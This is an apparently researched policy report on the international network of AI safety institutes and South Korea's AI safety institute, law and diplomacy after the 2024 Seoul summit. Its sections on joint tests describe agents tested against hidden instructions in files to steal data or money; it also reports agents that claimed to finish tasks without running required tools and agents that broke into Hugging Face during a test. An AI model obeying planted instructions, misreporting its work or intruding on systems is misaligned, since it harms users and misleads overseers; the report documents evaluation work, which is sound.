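| Where it came from | Britain's institute, the world's first, which other countries had followed | The American institute's existing partnerships, and the understanding reached in Seoul |
| Other institutes named | United States, Japan, Singapore | Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore, the EU's AI Office |
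| Next step | None given | A meeting in the San Francisco area later that year |
| Credit to Korea | Co-host of the summit | Thanked, with "our other partners", for the Statement of Intent |

Britain's Michelle Donelan said her country had "spearheaded the global movement on AI safety" and that others had answered its "call to arms". The British press release also said that cooperation "will include" sharing information about models, whereas the leaders had written only that their steps "may include" it.

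Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke less about history and more about next steps. Hers was the only announcement that included plans for a meeting, which later took place.

Neither government listed a Korean institute because South Korea, though it was co-hosting the network's launch, did not have one yet.

The United States later claimed more of the credit for the network. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), which gave the dates for San Francisco, described the May event as Raimondo's "announcement of the launch" of the network, without mentioning the leaders' agreement in the same sentence. On the evidence from May, Britain has the better claim to the idea and the United States to the practical launch.

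### The launch in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The American institute was the first chair.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a forum for technical experts that built on the Seoul Statement of Intent. Members set four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Like the Seoul text, the statement was non-binding, and members wrote "we plan to" throughout and "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" under every heading.

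They also agreed that assessments of the risks of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, principles that few governments would dispute.

Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text. The American standards agency, NIST, set out the pledges in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, or $7.2 million in all. This was the largest stated total, although the headline figure seems to include only the first year of it. The United States designated $3.8 million and the Knight Foundation, an American charity, $3 million.

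The pledge is Korea's clearest contribution to the launch, and its subject fit Yoon's concern about deepfakes. But Korea was to spend the money through its own institute's programme, and the network still had no budget of its own.

### Three joint tests

The members' most substantial work has been three joint tests. These mainly examined testing methods, and the members repeatedly warned against treating the results as judgments of particular models.

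| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two as agents and two as judges |
| Subject | Maths, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber skills | Safety of AI agents in nine languages; cyber skills |
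| Korea's recorded part | None beyond members' general input | Korean translation of the cyber tests; Korean-language review | Korean-language work; its own variation of the test |

#### The same model, different scores

The first exercise was a trial run to see whether three governments would get the same results. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model.

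On primary-school maths problems, Singapore at first scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%, although both teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports that the teams compared their code and the model's transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model produce while reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

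The reading test included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would make one up. The teams deliberately used different instructions for this test, and the gap between their results was wider. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the model gives is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The model scored 82.7 with the American team's prompt, which asked it to reason step by step and which the team had spent time improving. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's.

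The thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul therefore need an agreed test procedure as well as a number. If governments had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the same model would have crossed it in Washington and stayed below it in London and Singapore.

The model also did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. Members concluded that native speakers should help design future tests.

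#### What native speakers noticed

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members in the second exercise produced 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts tested models' safeguards on privacy, crime and intellectual property, and against "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around those safeguards.

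Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A second AI system graded the answers, and then people fluent in each language checked the grades. The automated grades were fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi, for which models may have less training data. A government that relied on automated grading could therefore wrongly conclude that a safeguard worked in a particular language.

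The exercise had weaknesses. The reported results came from a single run in each language, some languages had few reviewers, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about what counted as an acceptable answer. Members wanted more detailed grading rules next time.

Alongside this, Britain tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one public and one built by France, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and Korea translated the tasks to see whether the model's skill depended on the language of the prompt. Having learned from the maths episode, the teams agreed on their prompts beforehand, which shortened the review.

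Korea's other contribution was to evaluating language models in multiple languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), lists South Korea among the participants and has a chapter on Korean.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classes Kenya's role in the second test as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote that section of the report, but Singapore built the tools, ran the models and led the analysis. Kenya did not choose the models or the measures, and there is no record that it could repeat the test. The label seems a little harsh, since Kenya joined voluntarily and the members had discussed the risk categories together. But much of the description would also fit Korea, which, unlike Australia and Japan, is not recorded as having rerun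 any of the tests on its own systems.

#### Agents that can act

The third exercise moved on to agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task instead of just answering. Members published it in July 2025 to accompany their meeting in Vancouver, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) records. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task in the half that Singapore led:

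- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses.
- The user asks for something ordinary, but a file that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent should ignore the instruction. If it refuses the user's own request, it fails.
- The user's request is innocent but has a trap in it, for example a batch of posts to publish, one of which contains a password. The agent should ask, or leave out the secret. Again, a refusal is a failure.

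The second and third kinds stop an agent from scoring well by refusing everything. The tasks total 79 for fraud and 79 for leaks of sensitive information, and most were adapted from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks itself. All the tools were simulated so that no agent could do real damage, which made the tests somewhat less realistic.

Two AI judges and human reviewers then reviewed each agent's whole record, including its reasoning and tool use. Members calculated a pass rate from the human verdicts and a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a human and an AI judge disagreed. Using two judges of different sizes also let them check whether the choice of judge mattered.

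Testing agents in different languages raised a problem that testing chatbots had not. Members could easily translate requests, but agents also use tools, which are written in code, and members had to discuss which parts of that code a Telugu- or Korean-speaking programmer would write in their own language. They decided to follow local coding practice as far as possible. Few public benchmarks existed for agents, so members also rewrote some chatbot questions as instructions.

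South Korea played a larger role in this exercise than it had before. South Korea and France each ran their own variation of the test, while most members let Singapore run it and reviewed the answers. Britain led the half on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations.

The United States chaired the network at its launch but is not listed as a participant in the third exercise. It remained in the network, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists both it and Korea as attending the Vancouver meeting.

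### The network loses the word "safety"

Members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The membership did not change.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change of name to its "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, talked about trust, which the announcement linked to AI adoption, new jobs and growth. The regulatory news service MLex put the change more bluntly in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement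 and evaluation science* says the network's mandate changed as well as its name.

By then, the two governments that had claimed credit for launching the network had renamed their own institutes. Britain's had become the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would have been odd for either to keep leading a network of "safety institutes".

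The San Diego meeting also produced a short list of principles, published in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, check transcripts for errors, give a measure of uncertainty, and consider how a system behaves in different languages. The last principle plainly draws in part on the joint tests.

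Members could not agree on whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. They also could not settle how much to disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities, or how to evaluate a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

In its own account, CAISI pointed out that it had hosted the meeting and that the consensus reflected many of its existing efforts, including draft guidance on automated tests (NIST, 2026). It added that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, which is an unusual aim to announce for a scientific forum but explains why the United States stayed.

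### Back to Seoul, with guidance for testers

In July 2026, just over two years after the summit, the network met in Seoul. It met alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, as it had in Vancouver the year before, so the choice of city is weaker evidence of Korean leadership than it might seem. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France on the questions left open in San Diego, but none from Korea.

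The meeting coincided with the network's first piece of guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, and it covers automated tests that somebody else has already built. It takes a tester through the job in order:

1. Decide why the test is needed, and define exactly what it should measure.
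2. Survey the existing benchmarks and check that they measure that. Discard any that are too easy to separate the best models, and consider whether a model may have seen the questions in training.
3. Fix the procedure. Score every model's answers in the same way, but allow different prompts if the aim is to find out the most each model can do.
4. Try to draw out the model's full ability, and record every change made along the way.
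5. Run the test, keep track of the results and look for bugs.

Much of this addresses problems the institutes had run into themselves. The advice to check automated grades against human judgement on a sample comes from the second joint test, and the third step addresses the gap in reading scores from the first joint test.

The network's guidance does not cover red-teaming, agents, tests of a model's "propensity" to behave in certain ways, or how to interpret results. It also leaves out "human uplift studies", which measure how much an AI system helps people do something they could not otherwise do.

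The Ministerial Statement of May 2024 named two severe risks, that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons and that it could evade human oversight. These raise questions about how much a model would help someone make such weapons (uplift) and how likely it is to evade oversight (propensity). The network's first guidance is of limited use on either question, although interpreting test results was one of the four priorities in its mission statement.

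The focus on automated tests is understandable, because they are cheap to run and new evaluators will probably start with them. For agents and uplift studies, the network refers readers to work by others. It said it might cover the missing subjects later, and agents are next. Still, its first guidance came 20 months after the launch and covers the easiest part of the subject.

### OpenAI's proposal

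On 21 September 2026, OpenAI suggested a larger role for the institutes. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* outlined a way to connect national and international standards for frontier AI, with common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI said that a fully autonomous version is "not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it unless humans can keep control.

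The last section of the post is headed "The United States should lead". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*, OpenAI argued that if America held back, a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" would form around it.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that, under OpenAI's proposal, the institutes and other technical bodies would develop common benchmarks and risk assessments. It said the standards could include severity levels for incidents and thresholds for reporting them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) lists the institutes OpenAI named, including Korea's and those of Germany and India, two countries outside the network's original ten members. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into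 law, and OpenAI ruled out using them as a system of licences or approvals before release.

OpenAI had been moving towards this for months. In May, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, suggested creating a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency that might include China. He said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) that one way to start was to connect CAISI with other countries' institutes. OpenAI wrote in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that a network of national institutions could "recognize trusted evidence". That would be convenient for developers, which might then face one set of tests instead of several.

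OpenAI's interest in its proposal doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Incident reporting is its most useful part. The leaders in Seoul had included the monitoring of "AI harms and safety incidents" on their list, but two years and four months later OpenAI was still proposing common definitions for it.

Washington may not want the role. AFP, in Boursorama's *OpenAI propose au gouvernement américain de se coordonner avec les régulateurs nationaux*, noted that the Trump administration sees AI as a race to win and is reluctant to commit itself. AFP also says CAISI created the network in 2024, which gives the United States a larger part than Raimondo did when she promised to "help launch" it.

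Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI safety institute, told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that Korea would be willing to evaluate American and Chinese systems if the two powers ever needed a third country to do it. He called this a hope for now because Korea would first need the skills, and he rated Britain as the most advanced at testing frontier models. He had told the British coordinators in August that Korea would take an active part in any joint evaluation system. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at a Korean state institute, was less enthusiastic about OpenAI's plan. He said companies can call a document a standard, but writing it does not give it authority.

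### Was the new name a retreat?

The missing word is not the only evidence that it was. In 2024, members wrote that their institutes existed to help people understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. By 2026, the British coordinators described the work mainly in terms of trust and adoption, and members no longer agreed that a test needs to be linked to a possible harm. All three joint tests, which included prompts about crime, fraud and hacking, came out before the renaming. The advice that came out afterward was general and would apply equally to testing a customer service chatbot.

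However, the network had done little work specifically on severe risks. Its first joint test used school maths, and members said they were not trying to produce "safety-oriented results". It never declared a model too dangerous to release, and had no authority to do so. The ten members had shared an interest in measurement from the start, and the first test showed how much work their methods needed. The narrower name also made it easier for the United States to stay. Without CAISI, the network would have had no member from the country where most frontier developers are based.

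The second view explains the renaming better. The members chose a description that fitted their existing work and that all ten governments could accept. But the guidance they could agree on leaves out most of what their ministers had feared in Seoul, and a tester who follows every step of it will still not know whether a model is safe to release. The new name will have done little harm if the promised work on agents covers uplift and interpretation. Otherwise, the critics will have been right about the substance, whatever the motive was.

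### Whose network is it?

The dated evidence suggests that Britain proposed the network. Governments had resolved at Bletchley to support an international research network, and the Statement of Intent refers to the British text on testing. The United States has a rival claim because its plan was ready on the day. Nothing dated before the summit shows Korea proposing a network of institutes, and at Bletchley it proposed a UN organisation.

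Nobody has identified who drafted the Statement of Intent. The network's ten members later agreed on the mission statement jointly, and the 2026 guidance openly builds on an American draft.

The people who ran the network were mostly American, British and Singaporean. The United States chaired and hosted the launch, Singapore did most of the work on languages and agents, and the United Kingdom has coordinated the network since December 2025. South Korea paid for research on synthetic content, and the founding text is named after Seoul.

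Korea's record is best on keeping the network going. It joined at the launch, took on more work in each joint test and offered to do still more, even though its institute was only as old as the network.

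## South Korea's safety institute, AI law and diplomacy after the summit

At the leaders' session on 21 May 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea was working to set up its own AI safety institute and would join the planned network, Asia Business Daily reported. The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, six days after the network's first meeting ended in San Francisco.

The Seoul summit probably brought forward the opening of Korea's AI safety institute, because a government co-hosting the launch of a network of such institutes had a strong reason to build its own quickly. But Korea's science ministry had already promised after the Bletchley summit to look into a research institute for AI safety.

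It is harder to tell whether South Korea acted on the other commitments made at the summit. By late 2026 it had a safety institute and an AI law and was active in AI diplomacy, but it had little power over the companies that build the most advanced models.

### What the institute does

The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body under the science ministry, and has offices in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. Its staff test Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to Jung Hyun-jung (2026) in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*.

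Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, says it has no power to license a model or stop its release. The institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it, he said in Kim Dong-won's interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026).

The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, or about one every twelve days, according to Lee Na-yeon's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reported that only six people there carry out technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, though the three figures may not count exactly the same jobs. Six people could hardly study a model in depth every twelve days, so most of the 42 tests were probably standard ones that software can run.

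Outsiders can't check this, because the institute published very little about its results in its first year and a half. Its list of the 42 models, released in May 2026, mostly gave names and test subjects. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao, which the institute tested with a Korean telecoms standards body.

In June 2026 the institute published its first detailed report, on tests of AI agents it ran with Singapore's institute. The agents received ordinary instructions but sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information through errors of judgement. Some were good at completing tasks but bad at protecting data. Others claimed to have finished a task without running the tool it required. The report identifies the models only by letters.

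Kim has promised to publish as much as possible from now on unless the company concerned refuses, which is most likely when the results are bad.

People in the industry gave Lee Na-yeon another reason for the secrecy: detailed results would show how far Korean models trail the leading foreign ones. The institute would find it hard to ignore that worry, because the science ministry, which oversees it, also runs a contest to build "sovereign" Korean models, which the institute tests for safety. The ministry has an obvious interest in good results, though there is no evidence that the institute has softened any.

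In August 2026 the teams of Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research reached the contest's next stage, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. None of the three companies has signed the Commitments that the Korean government helped to announce in Seoul, though the government is supporting their models, which are among the country's most advanced. The companies may still take safety seriously, and the contest's expert judges gave LG's team good marks for managing AI risks.

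#### Getting access to models

Kim told Kim Dong-won that the institute still had to solve the problem of getting access to new models. It wants to test them before release, but companies don't grant access just because it asks. He hopes to secure access through diplomacy and regulation while his staff improve their skills.

The Commitments give him little help, because few of the companies that signed them have South Korea as their home government.

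Kim has also asked the Korean government for a shared test facility where companies could use the institute's equipment. It would be cut off from outside networks so that an accident during a test could not spread to other systems. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Tests are also becoming more expensive. To judge whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, evaluators now need to watch it find a weakness, enter a system and reach its target, and repeat the exercise many times.

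He admits that the institute can't do all this work alone. Testing whether an AI system helps people with dangerous chemicals requires different experts from testing whether a product could make teenagers addicted, so he wants private firms to specialise, with the institute helping them reach an international standard.

Much of what Kim plans next concerns everyday harm. In November 2026 the institute and the ministry recruited 80 members of the public to report AI errors and dangers, and a portal where anyone can report them may open in early 2027. Kim has said that people can be harmed by AI they have not used, giving the example of an honest student competing against others who cheat in exams with AI glasses. This focus is closer to the broad idea of safety that Yoon put forward at the summit than to the severe risks that Britain had wanted governments to discuss.

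### How much Korea spends on AI safety

The science ministry's draft budget for 2027 set aside 27.4 billion won (about $21 million) for AI safety and trust, and 6.15 trillion won, 224 times as much, for models, computing and data. Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party lawmaker, obtained these figures from the ministry, and Park Jong-jin (2026) reported them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The safety budget also covers work on deepfakes and ethics, so the institute's share is presumably smaller.

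The ratio exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because advanced chips cost far more than safety researchers. One project to buy GPU servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. But without that purchase the ratio would still be about 84 to 1, and the gap has grown since 2024, when the ratio was 36 to 1. Safety spending was due to rise by 36% in 2027, compared with 116% for models and infrastructure.

AI safety first received its own funding in South Korea's 2024 budget. The National Assembly normally passes each budget the previous December, so it probably approved this funding before the Seoul summit.

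The Assembly approved the Science Ministry's 2027 budget in December 2026, including 9.4 trillion won for what the ministry calls AI transformation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*.

### Agreements with OpenAI, Canada and Japan

On 17 June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. They plan to work on a global framework for evaluating AI and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society, but left the details to a later meeting. South Korea was the fourth country to make such an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

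The ministry signed similar memorandums with Google DeepMind in April and with Anthropic the day after the OpenAI deal. The Anthropic memorandum includes red-teaming agents and sharing information about cyber threats.

The institute can offer these companies Korean test data, which it has built itself. The network's joint tests had shown why results in English are not enough, so a developer in San Francisco has good reason to want that data. But the memorandums don't seem to have guaranteed the institute access to unreleased models, since Kim was still describing that access as something to be won five months after the OpenAI agreement.

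Under the agreement with Canada, announced on 8 July 2026, the two countries' safety institutes will exchange information on risks and testing methods, support common standards for evaluating frontier AI, and discuss the dangers of AI-generated content, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Kim said in the release that his institute saw itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa".

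Korean and Japanese researchers held their first joint workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. The Koreans explained how they attack models that handle images and sound as well as text, and the Japanese presented a project to build safety benchmarks for AI used in Japan. Both sides discussed testing across languages and cultures. Akinai Kanehiro noted in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) that the official account mentioned no signed agreement or plan for joint work.

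Kim wants foreign governments to accept Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in every country. The agreement with Canada could help with this. It would also follow the Seoul Declaration's call for interoperable rules, which other governments are pursuing too.

### Which models the AI Basic Act covers

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In *Global AI Governance South Korea*, Ko, Mok and Kim call the act the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's.

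The AI Framework Act's stricter rules mostly apply to "high-impact" AI, systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, energy and education. A hospital system can be high-impact even if it runs on a small model. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes this category as central to the law.

A separate rule covers the most advanced models, whatever people use them for. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists three conditions, and a system has to meet them all:

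- its training used more than a set amount of computing power
- it uses cutting-edge technology
- its level of risk could significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights

The ministry set the first condition at 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's figure and the same as the one in the rescinded American executive order. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* confirms that a system must also meet criteria published by the government.

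This is a high bar for Korean developers. In the second half of 2026, the government planned to support the sovereign-model teams with about 1,000 NVIDIA B200 chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a reasonable rough estimate, 1,000 of them would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Companies can add their own chips, but for now the rule is aimed mainly at foreign developers.

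That could soon change. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* that the government plans to buy 10,000 newer chips to build models that can compete with the world's best. Even if these ran only as fast as the older chips, they would reach the limit in under four months. The science ministry, which would enforce the rule, may therefore also pay for the first Korean model that meets the computing condition.

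The Act applies to systems that affect users or markets in South Korea, even if the company responsible is based abroad. Companies without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative.

### What developers must do

A developer covered by the rule must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, according to ECIPE's *Korea’s New AI Law*. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that developers may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users, and must report the results to the ministry.

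The ministry's draft safety notice included deadlines for these reports, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A company would report within three months of confirmation that the rule applies to it, then once a year. It would report a major change or a new risk within one month, and a serious incident within seven days.

The ministry can order a company to correct a breach of the safety duty, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $23,000) if it ignores the order. California's maximum fine is more than 40 times as high. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines could not start before January 2027. A fine of this size is too small to matter much to OpenAI or Google, although an official order might still embarrass them.

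| | The Commitments | The AI Basic Act's rule for advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The 20 companies that signed | Any developer whose system affects Korea and meets the conditions |
| Which models | Frontier AI, as each company interprets it | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, plus the government's other criteria |
| Risk assessment | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Throughout the system's life |
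| Thresholds for severe risks | Each company sets its own | None |
| Stopping | If mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No rule tied to the level of risk |
| Who sees the results | The public, with exceptions | The ministry |
| Reporting incidents | No specific duty | Within seven days, in the ministry's draft |
| Penalty | None | A fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring an order |

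The Act is stronger than the Commitments in two respects. It covers companies that did not sign the Commitments, and it gives a government regular reports, which that government can question.

The Act is weaker than the Commitments on the central promise made in Seoul. A developer could tell the ministry that its new model carried a very high risk, describe its safeguards and release the model anyway. The ministry would then need people who could judge whether those safeguards were adequate, and Korea's institute has six evaluators. The Act also doesn't require developers to publish safety frameworks, so it gives journalists and researchers less to examine than the Commitments do.

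#### A critic's alternative

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the law should drop the computing condition because computing power doesn't reliably predict risk. It recommends that the Assembly amend Article 12 so that the institute can test systems already in use in high-impact fields, track failures and publish its findings.

The first point is widely accepted, but it does less damage to the Korean rule than it seems to, because a system must also meet the other conditions. The proposal for the institute is more useful because it would give evaluators evidence from real use and a clear mandate to publish. But testing after release is too late for a model that could help someone make a weapon, and Kim most wants access to unreleased models. The Assembly could give the institute the power to test models both before and after release.

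### Did the summit shape the law?

There is no sign that lawmakers cited the summit when they passed the Act. The summit could have had some influence, since the vote came seven months later, but the Assembly had been considering AI bills since before Bletchley. The Act's emphasis on high-impact uses resembles the EU's law, and its computing figure matches the American executive order. The Act lacks the Commitments' contribution, a set of thresholds with a duty to stop.

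The one clear connection between the Act and the summit is the AI safety institute, which Yoon had promised there. The institute had been open for about a month when the Assembly voted. According to the US International Trade Administration, the Act provides legal grounds for such an institute. This permanent legal basis should make it harder for a later government to close it.

### From Yoon's summit to Lee's AI hub

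Yoon had little time to build on the summit because the National Assembly impeached him in December 2024, after he declared martial law. Lee Jae Myung of the rival Democratic Party became president in June 2025, and his government was at least as keen to host international AI bodies as Yoon's had been.

South Korea hosted the 2025 summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, in Gyeongju. The leaders' joint declaration provided for an "Asia-Pacific AI Center" in Korea, despite opposition from some countries. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), the center would be the first international AI body in the country.

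Lee's officials then pursued a larger project, a Global AI Hub that would bring the AI work of many international organisations together in Korea. They said six other countries had also bid, including the United States, China and Japan, and that some had offered far more money. Korea's delegation instead presented a plan for UN agencies to build a common AI platform and then apply it to their own projects. In March 2026 six UN-affiliated organisations signed letters of intent. Two months later nine international organisations and five development banks joined Korea in a statement. The government hopes to open the hub in 2027.

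This account comes mostly from the officials and politicians who ran the bid, so it is likely to be biased in their favor. Letters of intent also create few obligations. In May 2026 the government was still choosing a city and negotiating how many staff the UN would send.

The same people trace the plan to 2024, when Lee, then opposition leader, told the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho to develop an AI strategy. They don't credit Yoon's summit, but his government had called at Bletchley for a new AI organisation under the UN, so both sides of Korean politics wanted the UN to do more on AI. Cha also said that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean companies.

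In 2026 South Korea and Singapore became co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries that promotes the OECD's AI principles. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, co-chaired its council in New Delhi on 20 February. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026) reported that he called for responsible use and "tangible outcomes", and described Korea's progress in securing infrastructure and talent.

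### Leadership or publicity?

South Korea arguably followed through, and few countries outside the largest powers have done as much. It kept hosting events after the summit ended and its president lost office, and other governments trusted it enough to give it a chairmanship and a centre.

KISDI, a Korean state research institute for information and communications policy, was more critical, finding that Korea's part in the Global Partnership had centred on publicising its own policies. It urged the government to set agendas, join research projects and connect the partnership's work to domestic policy, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). The report came out in January 2026, just as Korea was taking the chair, so it describes earlier years. It also lists Korea's contributions, including help in drawing up the OECD principles.

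Both views have some merit, but they apply to different parts of the Seoul agenda. The hub is meant to help with problems such as climate change and food, and is a serious attempt to act on the promise of inclusivity. Korea has also spent heavily on innovation. But the hub, the APEC centre and the New Delhi meeting have added very little on severe risks from frontier AI. Korea has pursued the parts of the agenda that its own officials championed in 2024, and left most of the diplomacy on frontier safety to its small institute.

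### An evaluator between the United States and China

Kim's most ambitious idea for the institute is to have Korea test American and Chinese systems as a third country. When he raised it with Kim Dong-won in September 2026, Washington had just proposed that the two powers notify each other of serious AI incidents. That arrangement would not settle who checks the facts, since neither side is likely to let the other inspect its most important models. Kim thought AI might eventually need a control regime like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he wanted Korea to help discuss the restrictions rather than be subject to them.

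He said Korea would need both frontier technology and testing skills before it could take on the role. It has made some progress on the technology. The best of the sovereign models scored 47 on an international index in August 2026, 16 points behind the world leader, and the government ranked Korea third after the United States and China. Korea is further from having the testing skills. Britain's institute has been testing frontier models since November 2023 with a much larger staff, and Kim describes his institute's first two years as an effort to catch up.

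Korea would also have to persuade both the United States and China that it was neutral. It is an American ally, and the three major developers it has agreements with are all American-owned. China is outside the network. Officials who worked on the AI hub said international organisations saw Korea as a safe place to share data without depending on either power, but UN agencies working on food and climate have far fewer secrets to protect than a frontier developer or an army.

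Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean AI reliability company ThinkforBL, told Kim Dong-won that Korea should build its influence through practical experience. He compared AI standards to the blood pressure threshold for treatment, which doctors settled on only after long clinical experience. He thinks Korea should try out international standards in its own factories and public services and report where they fail. His company could gain from such work, but the advice is sound, and Korea can follow it without permission from the United States or China.
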